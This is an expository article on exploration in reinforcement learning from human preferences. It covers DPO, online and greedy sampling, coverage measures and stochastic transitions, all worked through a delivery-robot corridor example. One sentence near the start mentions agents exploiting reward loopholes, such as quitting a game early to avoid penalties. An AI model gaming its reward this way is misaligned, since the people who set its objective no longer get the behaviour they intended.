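# Exploration in reinforcement learning from human preferences

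## Learning from comparisons, and what the learner must find out

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act well when nobody can write down a numerical score for acting well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) tries things, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In the preference-based version, a person picks the better of two examples of the agent's behaviour, and the agent must work out what to do from many such choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The motive was that hand-written reward functions tend to have loopholes. For example, the survey mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

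The method became famous through language models, under the broader name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes preference training as one part of "post-training", the work developers do on a model after it has learned from bulk text. The other parts are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

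An agent that learns from comparisons gets feedback only on behaviour that somebody has produced. The exploration problem is deciding what to try and which pairs to show the rater.

### A robot and two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a short corridor on the left, with a door that is sometimes shut, and a long corridor on the right that is always clear. Theorists describe this as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions for the case where every attempt has a fixed length.

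A *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, such as being at the junction or in front of the door. An *action* is something it can do there, such as turning left. A *transition* is the step from a state and action to the next state. The transition for turning right is deterministic, because the robot always ends up in the clear corridor. The transition for turning left is stochastic, because the robot finds the door open with probability *p* and is otherwise stuck. The *horizon*, written *H*, is the number of steps in one attempt, or episode. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory*, written τ, is the full sequence of states and actions from one episode.

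A reward at each step represents the rater's satisfaction, and r(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory τ. Suppose the quick delivery on the left is worth 2, the slow one on the right is worth 1, and getting stuck is worth 0. The *value function* of a policy gives the average total reward the robot gets from a given state if it follows that policy. At the junction, the policy "go left" has value 2*p* and the policy "go right" has value 1, so going left is better exactly when the door is open more than half the time.

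A language model fits the same description. The prompt is the starting state, each action adds one token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the text so far plus that token. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *deterministic contextual MDP* for any problem with a random starting state and deterministic transitions after it. This covers a model answering one prompt, but not the robot with the unreliable door, where the same action can lead to different states.

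### What the rater contributes

In ordinary reinforcement learning the robot would see the numbers 2, 1 and 0, but here it never sees them. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) sets out the protocol in a form that much later theory shares. In each round the learner chooses two policies and runs each once, producing two trajectories. The rater picks one, and the learner receives a single bit indicating whether it was the first or the second. The bit doesn't give a score or show which step made the difference, so the learner also has to work out which parts of a trajectory the rater liked.

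To get from bits to rewards, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one trajectory depends on the difference in total reward:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a quick delivery (2) is on the left and a slow one (1) is on the right, the rater picks left with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73. If the slow delivery is replaced by a robot stuck at the door (0), that probability rises to σ(2 − 0) ≈ 0.88. When two trajectories are equally good, the rater picks each with probability 0.5.

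Under this model, the rater's inconsistency is useful because the frequency of each choice shows how large the difference in reward is. But large differences are harder to estimate. A difference of 5 gives 99.3% agreement and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%, so telling them apart takes a great many labels. Many theoretical guarantees therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

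Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes none of the formula's probabilities, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level.

### From comparisons to a policy

The older route has two stages. The learner first fits a reward function to the comparisons, choosing the one under which the rater's actual choices are most probable, and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. For language models the second stage usually includes a penalty for straying from a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts:

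$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\, r(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} \right]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over trajectories that the policy π produces. π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that π gives to the actions along τ, and π_ref(τ) is the same product for the reference policy. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another, which is why people call this the KL-regularised objective. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The fitted reward is accurate only near the kind of behaviour it was fitted on, and without the penalty the model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

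For a single choice, the best policy has an exact formula. It multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the door is always open, so that left always earns 2 and right always earns 1, and the reference policy goes left only 10% of the time. The best policy then goes left 23% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 0.25. Small β is the setting of interest for finding new behaviour, but even then an option with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero.

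Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula around. If each reward function determines a best policy, then a policy can stand in for a reward function: up to a constant that depends only on the starting state, the reward is β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference. (Across several steps, this rearrangement relies on deterministic transitions.) Put it into the Bradley-Terry formula and the constant cancels, because both trajectories begin in the same state. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

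$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(\tau_+,\tau_-)} \log \sigma\left( \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau_+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau_-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_-)} \right)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons, where τ₊ is the trajectory the rater chose and τ₋ is the one the rater rejected. Training adjusts π to make L small, without a separate reward function.

In the corridor example, with β = 1 and a single comparison that left won, the loss is 0.69 while the policy still equals the reference, because both log-ratios are zero. The loss drops to 0.11 if the probability of left rises from 10% to 50%. Training on that comparison alone would keep raising the probability of left toward 100%. With a large number of comparisons, of which left wins 73%, the loss is lowest when the policy goes left 23% of the time, which matches the exact formula.

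The worse the current policy ranks a pair, the more that comparison changes the policy. A comparison that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin changes it very little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

### Two separate things to find out

The robot does not know how the world responds, which here means the probability *p* that the door is open. It also does not know what the rater wants, which the numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent.

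Different data reduce each kind of ignorance. If the robot takes the left corridor fifty times at night with no rater present, it will have a decent estimate of *p* but know nothing more about whether anybody minds a slow delivery. Asking a rater to compare the same two recordings a hundred times, one of a quick delivery on the left and one of a slow delivery on the right, pins down the difference in reward but not how often the door is open. A learner that understood the rater perfectly but believed *p* to be 0.4 when it was 0.7 would still pick the wrong corridor.

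Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this separation. It collects all its trajectories, then all the labels, and only then fits a reward and computes a policy. They proved that the number of labels it needs depends on the complexity of the reward function and not on the transitions. The proof assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory. Still, the approach is useful in practice because human labels are usually the expensive part, and raters don't have to wait while a robot collects trajectories.

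The separation is limited because a rater can compare only trajectories that exist. If the robot cannot find its way to some part of the building, it gets no labels about that part either. The aims also conflict, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as a choice between visiting states that may be bad but would help in learning the reward, and visiting states that currently look good.

### Two principles for choosing what to try

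*Optimism* means acting on the most favourable hypothesis consistent with the data. In its simplest form, the learner keeps an average reward for each option, adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries the option more often, and picks the option with the highest total. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the bonus falls with the square root of the number of tries, so an option with 4 tries gets five times the bonus of one with 100. Acting on the favourable hypothesis does no harm if it is right and produces the data to correct it if it is wrong. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a learner could look optimistic by adding a million to every reward, and the data would never contradict it. One remedy is to measure reward relative to a baseline policy. Several recent methods attach optimism directly to DPO, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning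 from Human Feedback* (2026) describes their common form as an exploration bonus added to the training objective.

*Posterior sampling* uses a random hypothesis instead of the most favourable one. The learner keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses (the posterior), draws one, and acts as if it were true. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) keeps one distribution for the transitions and another for the rater's rewards. In each round, the algorithm draws from both, computes the best policy for that draw, and repeats this to get a second policy to compare with the first. Early on, one draw might put the door's chance of being open at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, so the robot goes left once and right once, and the rater has two different routes to compare. As evidence accumulates, the draws start to agree and exploration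 decreases automatically.

### Measuring how well a learner explores

*Regret* is the total reward lost, over all rounds, by not following the best policy from the start. Since each round involves two policies, Pacchiano and colleagues charge the learner for the average shortfall of the pair:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V^{\star} - \frac{V^{\pi_t^1} + V^{\pi_t^2}}{2} \right)$$

V⋆ is the value of the best policy, T is the number of rounds, and the other two terms are the values of the policies the learner ran in round *t*. If the door is open 70% of the time, left is worth 1.4 and right is worth 1, so a round that tries both has an average shortfall of 0.2. Novoseller and colleagues add the two shortfalls instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure.

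The learner must trade off regret, which counts both trajectories in a pair, against information about the reward, which comes only from the difference between them. Running the best policy twice adds no regret, but if both the transitions and the policy are deterministic, the two trajectories are identical and the rater's answer gives no information about the reward.

*Sample complexity* is the amount of data a learner needs to identify, with high probability, a policy within a tolerance ε of the best. It ignores how badly the learner behaves while collecting that data, so it suits a robot in a simulator better than one in a hospital. A regret guarantee usually gives a sample-complexity guarantee as well, because the learner can stop after T rounds and pick at random one of the policies it has used. If total regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T. Reaching tolerance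 ε then takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so halving the tolerance quadruples the data needed. In small problems these bounds also grow with the number of states and actions. For very large problems, theorists need another measure of difficulty, such as coverability, which describes how well one fixed distribution could cover everything the allowed policies might visit.

In preference learning, "amount of data" can mean the number of episodes or the number of labels. An algorithm may need few of one and many of the other, so it matters which of them a theorem bounds.

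### Four terms that sound alike

| Term | What the learner does without | In the corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model-free | A separately fitted reward function | The robot adjusts its policy straight from the rater's choices |
| Reward-free exploration | Any reward or preference while it gathers data | The robot maps both corridors before a rater arrives |
| Model-free | An estimate of the transitions | The robot never estimates how often the door is open |
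| Offline learning | Any new data | The robot studies old recordings and stays parked |

Much of the confusion comes from the word "model", which refers to a reward function in "reward-model-free" but mainly to the transitions in "model-free". DPO on an existing set of comparisons is reward-model-free, model-free and offline, and it involves no reward-free exploration. If the same system generates fresh answers for raters during training, it is no longer offline, though it still fits no separate reward function. The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues fits a reward function and estimates the transitions, and it gathers its trajectories before collecting any preferences.

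In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that explores without a reward and must then produce a near-optimal policy for any reward function it is given, without collecting more data. They proved that the number of episodes this learner needs must grow with the square of the number of states, whereas a learner that knows its reward function in advance needs a number that grows only in direct proportion. But one round of reward-free exploration serves for any number of reward functions, which is attractive when the rater's wishes are still unknown.

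An offline learner cannot make that exchange. If the recordings contain no trips down the left corridor, the learner cannot find out from them how often the door is open, and raters have no deliveries along that route to judge.

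## Why sampling from the current policy is not enough

The obvious remedy for an offline learner's fixed dataset is to let it collect new data, as online DPO does. In each round, online DPO fits a policy to all the comparisons so far, runs that policy twice from the same starting state, and adds the rater's choice between the two runs to its data. This is *passive exploration*, because the only source of variety is the policy's own randomness. In *deliberate exploration*, the learner chooses behaviours or comparisons because it expects them to be informative.

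Theorists disagree about whether passive exploration is enough. The answer depends mostly on the KL penalty strength β and on how often the reference policy already produces good responses.

### A corridor the robot almost never tries

Xie and colleagues proved that passive exploration can fail on a problem with only two actions. Their example fits the delivery robot if the door on the left is always open. The quick delivery on the left is worth 1, and the slow one on the right is worth 1/2. The reference policy goes left with probability *q* = exp(−1/(8β)). With β = 0.05, *q* is about 8%, while the best policy for the KL-regularised objective goes left more than 99.9% of the time.

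The learner has two candidate policies, the reference policy and the best one, and it starts with the reference policy. In the first round, both runs go right with probability (1 − *q*)², so the rater usually sees two identical deliveries. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, and the comparison adds 0.69 to the loss for either policy. Both candidates fit the data equally well, so the learner keeps the reference policy and samples from it again in the next round.

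The chance of this happening T times in a row is (1 − *q*)²ᵀ. When T reaches 1/(2*q*), that chance is still around 37%. Meanwhile the learner is losing a lot. A policy that always goes left earns 1 and pays a penalty of β log(1/*q*), which is exactly 1/8, so it scores 7/8. The reference policy pays no penalty but earns only 1/2 + *q*/2. The gap is at least 1/8 for every β below about 0.087, which gives the theorem. With constant probability,

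$$\max_{\pi} J_\beta(\pi) - J_\beta(\pi^{(t)}) \ge \tfrac{1}{8} \quad \text{in every round, for all } T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

where π⁽ᵗ⁾ is the learner's policy in round *t*.

| β | How often the reference policy goes left | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |

Six rounds would be manageable, but 134,000 labels would be too many. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) report in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that standard implementations typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. These values are only roughly comparable to those in the example, because the effect of β depends on its size relative to the range of rewards, and the example assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

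The 8 in the exponent isn't a natural limit either. If the reference policy goes left with probability exp(−3/(8β)), the same argument still gives a gap of about 1/8, and the wait at β = 0.05 rises from 6 rounds to about 900.

The example depends on how the learner breaks ties. A learner that switched policies whenever the data did not favor its current one would find the left corridor immediately, but only by luck. It is more realistic to assume that the learner keeps its current policy, because a comparison between two identical trajectories has zero gradient and gradient descent then leaves the policy unchanged.

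### Why fresh samples do not cure this

Several research groups had argued that DPO does worse than older methods because it learns from a fixed set of responses, and that the solution is on-policy sampling, which means labelling fresh responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues point out that they are studying a different problem. In the corridor example every sample is fresh, but no comparison can change the policy until the robot goes left. The same exponential wait applies to offline DPO and to Iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs from each policy instead of a single pair.

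Suppose instead that the learner sends the robot left once and right once in every round. The rater prefers the quick delivery with probability σ(1/2) ≈ 0.62, so after about 40 comparisons the majority favours left with 95% probability. The number of comparisons needed does not depend on β. At β = 0.01, by contrast, the passive learner has a better than one-in-three chance of never having gone left in 134,000 rounds.

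Xie and colleagues also note that drawing both trajectories from the current policy can prevent proper exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers good behaviour well. This could happen, for example, if the policy becomes nearly deterministic too early and then mostly produces identical pairs. Their algorithm instead draws one trajectory from the current policy and the other from the reference policy.

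### Coverage and coverability

The corridor problem is small, with two options and one fact to learn. It is hard for online DPO only because the reference policy is a poor source of data. Theorists separate these two things with two measures. *Concentrability* measures how well the reference policy covers everything the learner might want to do:

$$C_{\mathrm{conc}}(\Pi) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \sup_{\tau}\, \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}$$

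Here Π is the set of allowed policies and "sup" means the largest value. If some allowed policy produces a trajectory a thousand times as often as the reference policy does, concentrability is at least 1,000. *Coverability* replaces the reference policy with the best possible source of data:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\, \sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \sup_{\tau}\, \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

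The term dᵖ(τ) is the probability that running the policy π produces the trajectory τ (the superscript p stands for π). Here μ can be any distribution over trajectories, and "inf" means choosing the μ that makes the result smallest.

Suppose any policy is allowed in the two corridors. If μ puts half its weight on each corridor, no policy takes either corridor with more than 1/0.5 = 2 times the probability μ gives it. Any other μ does worse because it gives one corridor less than half. Coverability is therefore 2 for every β. Concentrability is 1/*q*, because a policy that always goes left does so 1/*q* times as often as the reference policy. This is 12 at β = 0.05, 518 at β = 0.02 and 268,000 at β = 0.01.

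The learner never has to find μ or sample from it, because μ appears only in proofs. There, a small coverability limits how many times the learner can encounter substantially new behaviour. XPO, Xie and colleagues' version of online DPO with an exploration bonus, needs an amount of data that grows with coverability and has no factor of exp(1/β).

However, coverability is not always small. If every policy is allowed, it is as large as the number of possible responses, which already exceeds 10¹⁴ for three-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It can be much smaller if the allowed policies are highly correlated or spread their probability over many responses. Deliberate exploration has a provable advantage when coverability is small and the reference policy still misses good responses.

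### What the starting model already contains

Concentrability is pessimistic because it counts behaviour that no sensible learner would want. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) instead measure how well the reference policy covers the best policy alone. Their coverage coefficient, written C⋆ here, is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy to get a good one by chance.

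Online DPO can need at least as many labels as the smaller of C⋆ and exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. A small β therefore does no harm by itself. If the model gives a good answer one time in ten, passive exploration has good answers to learn from, however weak the penalty. When R_max is below β, the penalty is strong enough that online DPO uses data efficiently even when C⋆ is large.

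Deliberate exploration can make the number of labels independent of C⋆, but Foster and colleagues proved that it cannot do the same for the amount of computation. They studied algorithms that can find responses only by sampling from a model, and constructed a problem with one good response among many. On this problem, an algorithm must either search through a number of parameter settings that grows exponentially with the number of features or draw about C⋆ responses from the reference policy.

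The SpannerSampling algorithm uses more computation to reduce the number of labels it needs, because labels are usually more expensive. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests feedback only when the two responses differ in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The number of labels stays bounded no matter how many responses it draws. The analysis covers models whose preferences are linear in a set of features and uses numerical rewards, though according to the paper that introduced it, the algorithm extends readily to comparisons.

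*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports a similar need for coverage in methods that leave the model unchanged and choose among its sampled answers. Both papers cite evidence that existing language models have good coverage on some tasks. This is encouraging for passive exploration on those tasks, but we can learn little from it about the answers that exploration is meant to find, which current models almost never produce.

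### The case for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their learner fits a reward function to the comparisons, computes the policy that would be best if the fit were exact, and draws one response from that policy and one from the reference policy, with no exploration bonus. For problems with a single prompt and a single response, they proved that its regret on the KL-regularised objective grows only like log T. Without the KL penalty, no algorithm can guarantee better than √T.

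The proof uses the exact formula for the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that the best policy and the reference policy give an option differ by a factor of at most exp(1/β). An option that the best policy uses often therefore cannot be too rare under the reference policy, so passive sampling will eventually find it.

The regret bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it also carries a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and 2.7 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. When β is small, the bound may therefore become useful only after a very large number of rounds.

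Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exp(1/β) factor is necessary. The corridor example implies that the factor must grow exponentially in 1/β, though it could be far smaller than exp(1/β). Suppose the candidate reward functions include one under which both corridors are equally good. Greedy sampling first draws both runs from the reference policy, so it receives the same uninformative pairs as online DPO. If it also breaks ties the same way, it loses at least 1/8 per round for about ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

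Their experiments don't test this, because they all use β = 1. With six possible actions, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. Exploration has little to gain at that setting. In the corridor example, if the reference policy goes left 10% of the time and β = 1, the best policy goes left only 15% of the time. A learner that never moved from the reference policy would lose just 0.013 per round.

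Optimism avoids the exponential, at least when the learner sees numerical rewards. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that combines the usual optimistic bonus for each of K options with the formula for the best policy. The paper proves that this learner's regret is at most on the order of K(log T)²/β, and that no algorithm can do much better than K(log T)/β. At β = 0.01, the factor 1/β is 100.

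With the bonus, the left corridor, which the robot has never tried, is valued at 1, the highest possible reward. The right corridor is valued at its average reward of 1/2 plus a bonus that shrinks with each trip. Once that total falls below 7/8, the gap between the two values outweighs the reference policy's tendency to go right. With β = 0.01, 134,000 planned rounds and a 5% allowance for error, this takes about 220 trips.

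Ji and colleagues note that logarithmic regret appears only after about K/β² rounds, or 20,000 rounds for two options at β = 0.01. Before that, regret grows like √T, much as it would without a penalty. They also note that low regret on the penalised objective does not guarantee low regret on the reward, because a strong penalty keeps even the best policy under that objective close to the reference.

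Greedy sampling does have an advantage when the reward function is complicated. Bounds for optimistic methods usually grow with the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the number of times a learner can mispredict a reward despite fitting all its earlier observations, and which can be very large. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a bound for greedy sampling that does not depend on the eluder dimension but has a factor of exp(2/β)/β.

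With numerical rewards, the comparable optimistic bound has the eluder dimension in place of exp(2/β). Ignoring other constants, if the eluder dimension is a million, the greedy bound is smaller when β is above about 0.145. At β = 0.05, the dimension would have to exceed 10¹⁷ for the greedy bound to be smaller. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under strong regularisation, but that added exploration becomes better as regularisation weakens.

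*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for greedy sampling that contains no exponential in 1/β. It applies to a broad family of penalties, including KL. But the bound requires the features of the responses to be well covered, and it grows as the constant measuring this coverage shrinks. That requirement may not hold if a good response is both rare and unlike the others.

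For rewards between 0 and 1, greedy sampling is a sound choice when β is near 1 or when the reference policy already produces good answers reasonably often. When β is a few hundredths and the good answer is very rare, the guarantees for greedy sampling are too weak to be useful, and the corridor example shows that it can actually fail.

Kim and colleagues defend passive exploration on different grounds. They accept that a learner sampling from the reference policy can need exponentially many samples before it learns anything, but they object that Proposition 2.1, the corridor result, does not cover what happens afterwards. Once a batch is large enough to contain some good responses, the updated policy produces more of them, which makes the next batch more informative.

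For models that are linear in known features, on-policy DPO provably converges to the best policy exponentially fast in the number of batches. An offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² samples to bring the policy's parameters within ε of the target, where C is the number of samples needed to get started. The on-policy learner needs only about C log(1/ε) samples, or a number that grows like 1/ε² without the factor C, whichever is larger. This helps explain why on-policy DPO beat offline DPO in the accompanying language-model experiments without any exploration bonus.

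The starting sample requirement C remains, and Kim and colleagues propose a way to remove it. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses. This is also deliberate exploration, because they design the fixed distribution before training so that the comparisons are informative about every feature. The method reaches the target in two rounds, and the number of samples it needs no longer depends on how well the reference policy covers good behaviour.

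## What changes when the same action can lead to different states

The door on the left was always open in the previous section's calculations. DPO and the methods built on it depend on this kind of certainty because they treat the policy's log-ratio as a reward, which is exact for a single trajectory only when transitions are deterministic. If the door is sometimes shut, part of each run's reward comes from chance, which the DPO loss does not account for.

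### The identity behind DPO

Let V(s) be the best score a learner can get from state s on the KL-regularised objective. Let Q(s,a) be the best score if it first takes action a, leaving out the penalty for a itself, and let R(s,a) be the reward for that step. The exact formula for a single choice then carries over to every step of a longer problem, with Q in place of the reward:

$$\pi^{\star}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

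Taking logarithms gives β times the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference policy as Q(s,a) − V(s), which is called the *advantage* of the action.

If transitions are deterministic, the action leads to one known state s′, and Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s′). The log-ratio for one step, times β, is therefore R(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). In a run of two steps, the first contributes +V(s₂) and the second −V(s₂), so the value of the middle state drops out. The same happens at every intermediate state of a longer run, and the value after the last step is zero. This leaves

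$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^{\star}(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = r(\tau) - V(s_1)$$

for every trajectory τ. V(s₁) is the constant that cancels in the DPO loss.

The original derivation of DPO treated a whole response as one choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) redid the derivation token by token in *From r to Q*, and Xie and colleagues extended it to every deterministic contextual MDP, even if the learner doesn't know the transitions. The exploration bonus in XPO relies on the resulting identity.

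Xie and colleagues also showed that when the policy is not yet optimal, the log-ratio equals the trajectory's reward, minus a constant, plus the sum of the policy's *Bellman errors*. These are the amounts by which the values implied by the policy violate Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s′) at each step. Fitting a policy to comparisons of whole trajectories therefore also fits a value function.

### The luck term

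With stochastic transitions, the value of an action depends on an average over the states that might follow:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

The average no longer cancels against the value of the state that the robot actually reached. Adding up the steps now gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^{\star}(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = r(\tau) - V(s_1) - L(\tau), \qquad L(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s_h, a_h\big] \Big)$$

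The *luck term* L(τ) is positive when the state transitions turn out better for the robot than its actions would produce on average, and negative when they turn out worse. It averages zero under any policy, so the original identity still holds on average. But a rater compares two particular runs, each with its own value of L(τ).

For this reason, Xie and colleagues believe that the DPO loss is unsuitable for stochastic transitions without further changes. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) likewise describes DPO and online DPO as designed only for deterministic problems. However, the identity can still hold when an agent interacts with the outside world. For example, *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that running the same code in the same state always gives the same output, so the output has probability 1 and adds no randomness.

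Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference still equals the advantage of each action when transitions are stochastic. A policy can therefore still represent the right behaviour, but learning it from comparisons is difficult because the rewards being compared depend partly on luck.

### A safe corridor and a risky one

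Suppose the delivery robot earns 5 for going right, where the corridor is always clear. Going left earns 7 if the door is open, which happens with probability 0.6, and 0 if the robot gets stuck. The average reward for going left is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, so going right is better by 0.8. Let β = 1, and let the reference policy choose each corridor half the time. The best policy for the KL-regularised objective then goes left 31% of the time.

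Here is how the reward of each run splits up under that policy. The last three columns add up to the reward.

| Run | Reward | V(s₁) | Log-ratio | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 4.68 | +0.32 | 0 |
| Left, door open | 7 | 4.68 | −0.48 | +2.8 |
| Left, door shut | 0 | 4.68 | −0.48 | −4.2 |

Both runs on the left have the same log-ratio because the robot took the same action in both. Their rewards differ by 7 purely by luck.

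Now let a rater compare one run on each side by how it turned out. If the door was open, the rater prefers the left run with probability σ(7 − 5) ≈ 0.881. If it was shut, the probability is σ(0 − 5) ≈ 0.007. Over many comparisons, the left run wins

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.531$$

of the time. DPO has a single number for going left, so it fits the log-odds of that overall rate, log(0.531/0.469) ≈ +0.12. The true difference in value is −0.8. The fitted policy goes left 53% of the time instead of 31%, and collecting more comparisons only makes it more certain of the wrong answer.

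A smaller β makes the error worse. At β = 0.1, DPO trained on the same comparisons would go left 78% of the time, while the best policy would do so about 0.03% of the time. As the previous section showed, deliberate exploration is also most useful when β is small, so this error and the need for exploration are likely to occur together.

The sign is wrong because the logistic function flattens out. A stuck robot already loses almost every comparison, so making the failure worse can add few losses. If getting stuck damaged the robot and gave a reward of −100, the average reward on the left would fall to −35.8, but the left run would still win 52.8% of comparisons and DPO would still favour the left.

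When the rewards are close together, the logistic function is nearly a straight line and averaging causes little error. If the three rewards are divided by ten, DPO fits a difference of −0.076, while the true difference is −0.08.

Even when rewards are small, DPO over several steps can reinforce actions just because they followed a lucky outcome. Suppose the robot can beep or stay silent after it reaches the door, and raters don't care which. The reference policy beeps half the time, but in the recordings the robot beeped nine times out of ten. Raters prefer runs in which the door was open, and most of those contain a beep. DPO can raise the log-ratios of these runs by making a beep more likely after an open door, even though beeping has no value.

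### What a reward model does with the same comparisons

A reward model can give the two left runs different scores. From the comparisons with an open door, it learns that a quick delivery is worth log(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2 more than a slow one. From those with a shut door, it learns that getting stuck is worth 5 less. If the robot knows that the door is open 60% of the time, it can combine the two:

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -0.8$$

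This difference is correct, and it comes from the same labels that caused DPO's error. The reward model can also learn from comparisons between two runs that both went left, one lucky and one not. DPO learns nothing from such a pair because the log-ratios cancel.

However, the model has to score the outcome. A model given only the robot's choice at the junction would assign a single score to going left, and would fit +0.12 as DPO does. Estimating the large gap between a slow delivery and a stuck robot also takes many labels.

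### Why the robot has to go back

The calculation above also assumed that the robot knew the door's odds. One trip is enough to learn where an action leads in a deterministic world, but not in a stochastic one. If the robot finds the door open once, the door could be nearly always open or usually shut, so the robot has to return to the same junction and turn left again to learn the odds.

Going left is worth more than going right only if the door is open more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%. If the door is actually open 60% of the time, the robot needs roughly 70 trips before its estimate is reliably below that threshold. No rater has to judge these trips, but in a large environment the robot may have to visit every uncertain transition repeatedly.

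A learner can estimate values directly, without estimating transition probabilities, but this leads to the *double-sampling problem*. The natural approach is to choose the value function that best fits the recorded transitions, measuring fit by the squared gap between Q(s,a) and R(s,a) + V(s′), where s′ is the state that followed. The true values make every gap zero when transitions are deterministic, but not when they are stochastic, because V(s′) then varies each time the same action is taken in the same state. The average squared gap is the square of the real error plus the variance of V(s′), so a learner that minimises it will reduce the variance by giving good and bad next states values that are too similar.

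Suppose the robot in the corridors first reaches the door and collects its reward in a second step. The true values are 7 at an open door, 0 at a shut one and 4.2 for going left. With these values, the average squared gap, summed over the two steps, is 11.76. Changing the values to 5.6 at an open door and 2.1 at a shut one lowers it to 5.88, the minimum possible, and leaves the estimate for going left at 4.2. The fit is closer, but a learner with these values would choose being stuck at a shut door over a certain reward of 2.

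Two independent samples of the next state solve the problem, which is where the name comes from. The learner takes the same action from the same state twice and multiplies the two gaps together. Because the random parts of the two gaps are independent, they average out of the product and leave only the square of the real error. In a simulator, this can be as easy as restoring a saved state. Outside a simulator, it may be impossible. Oh and colleagues give the examples of an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file.

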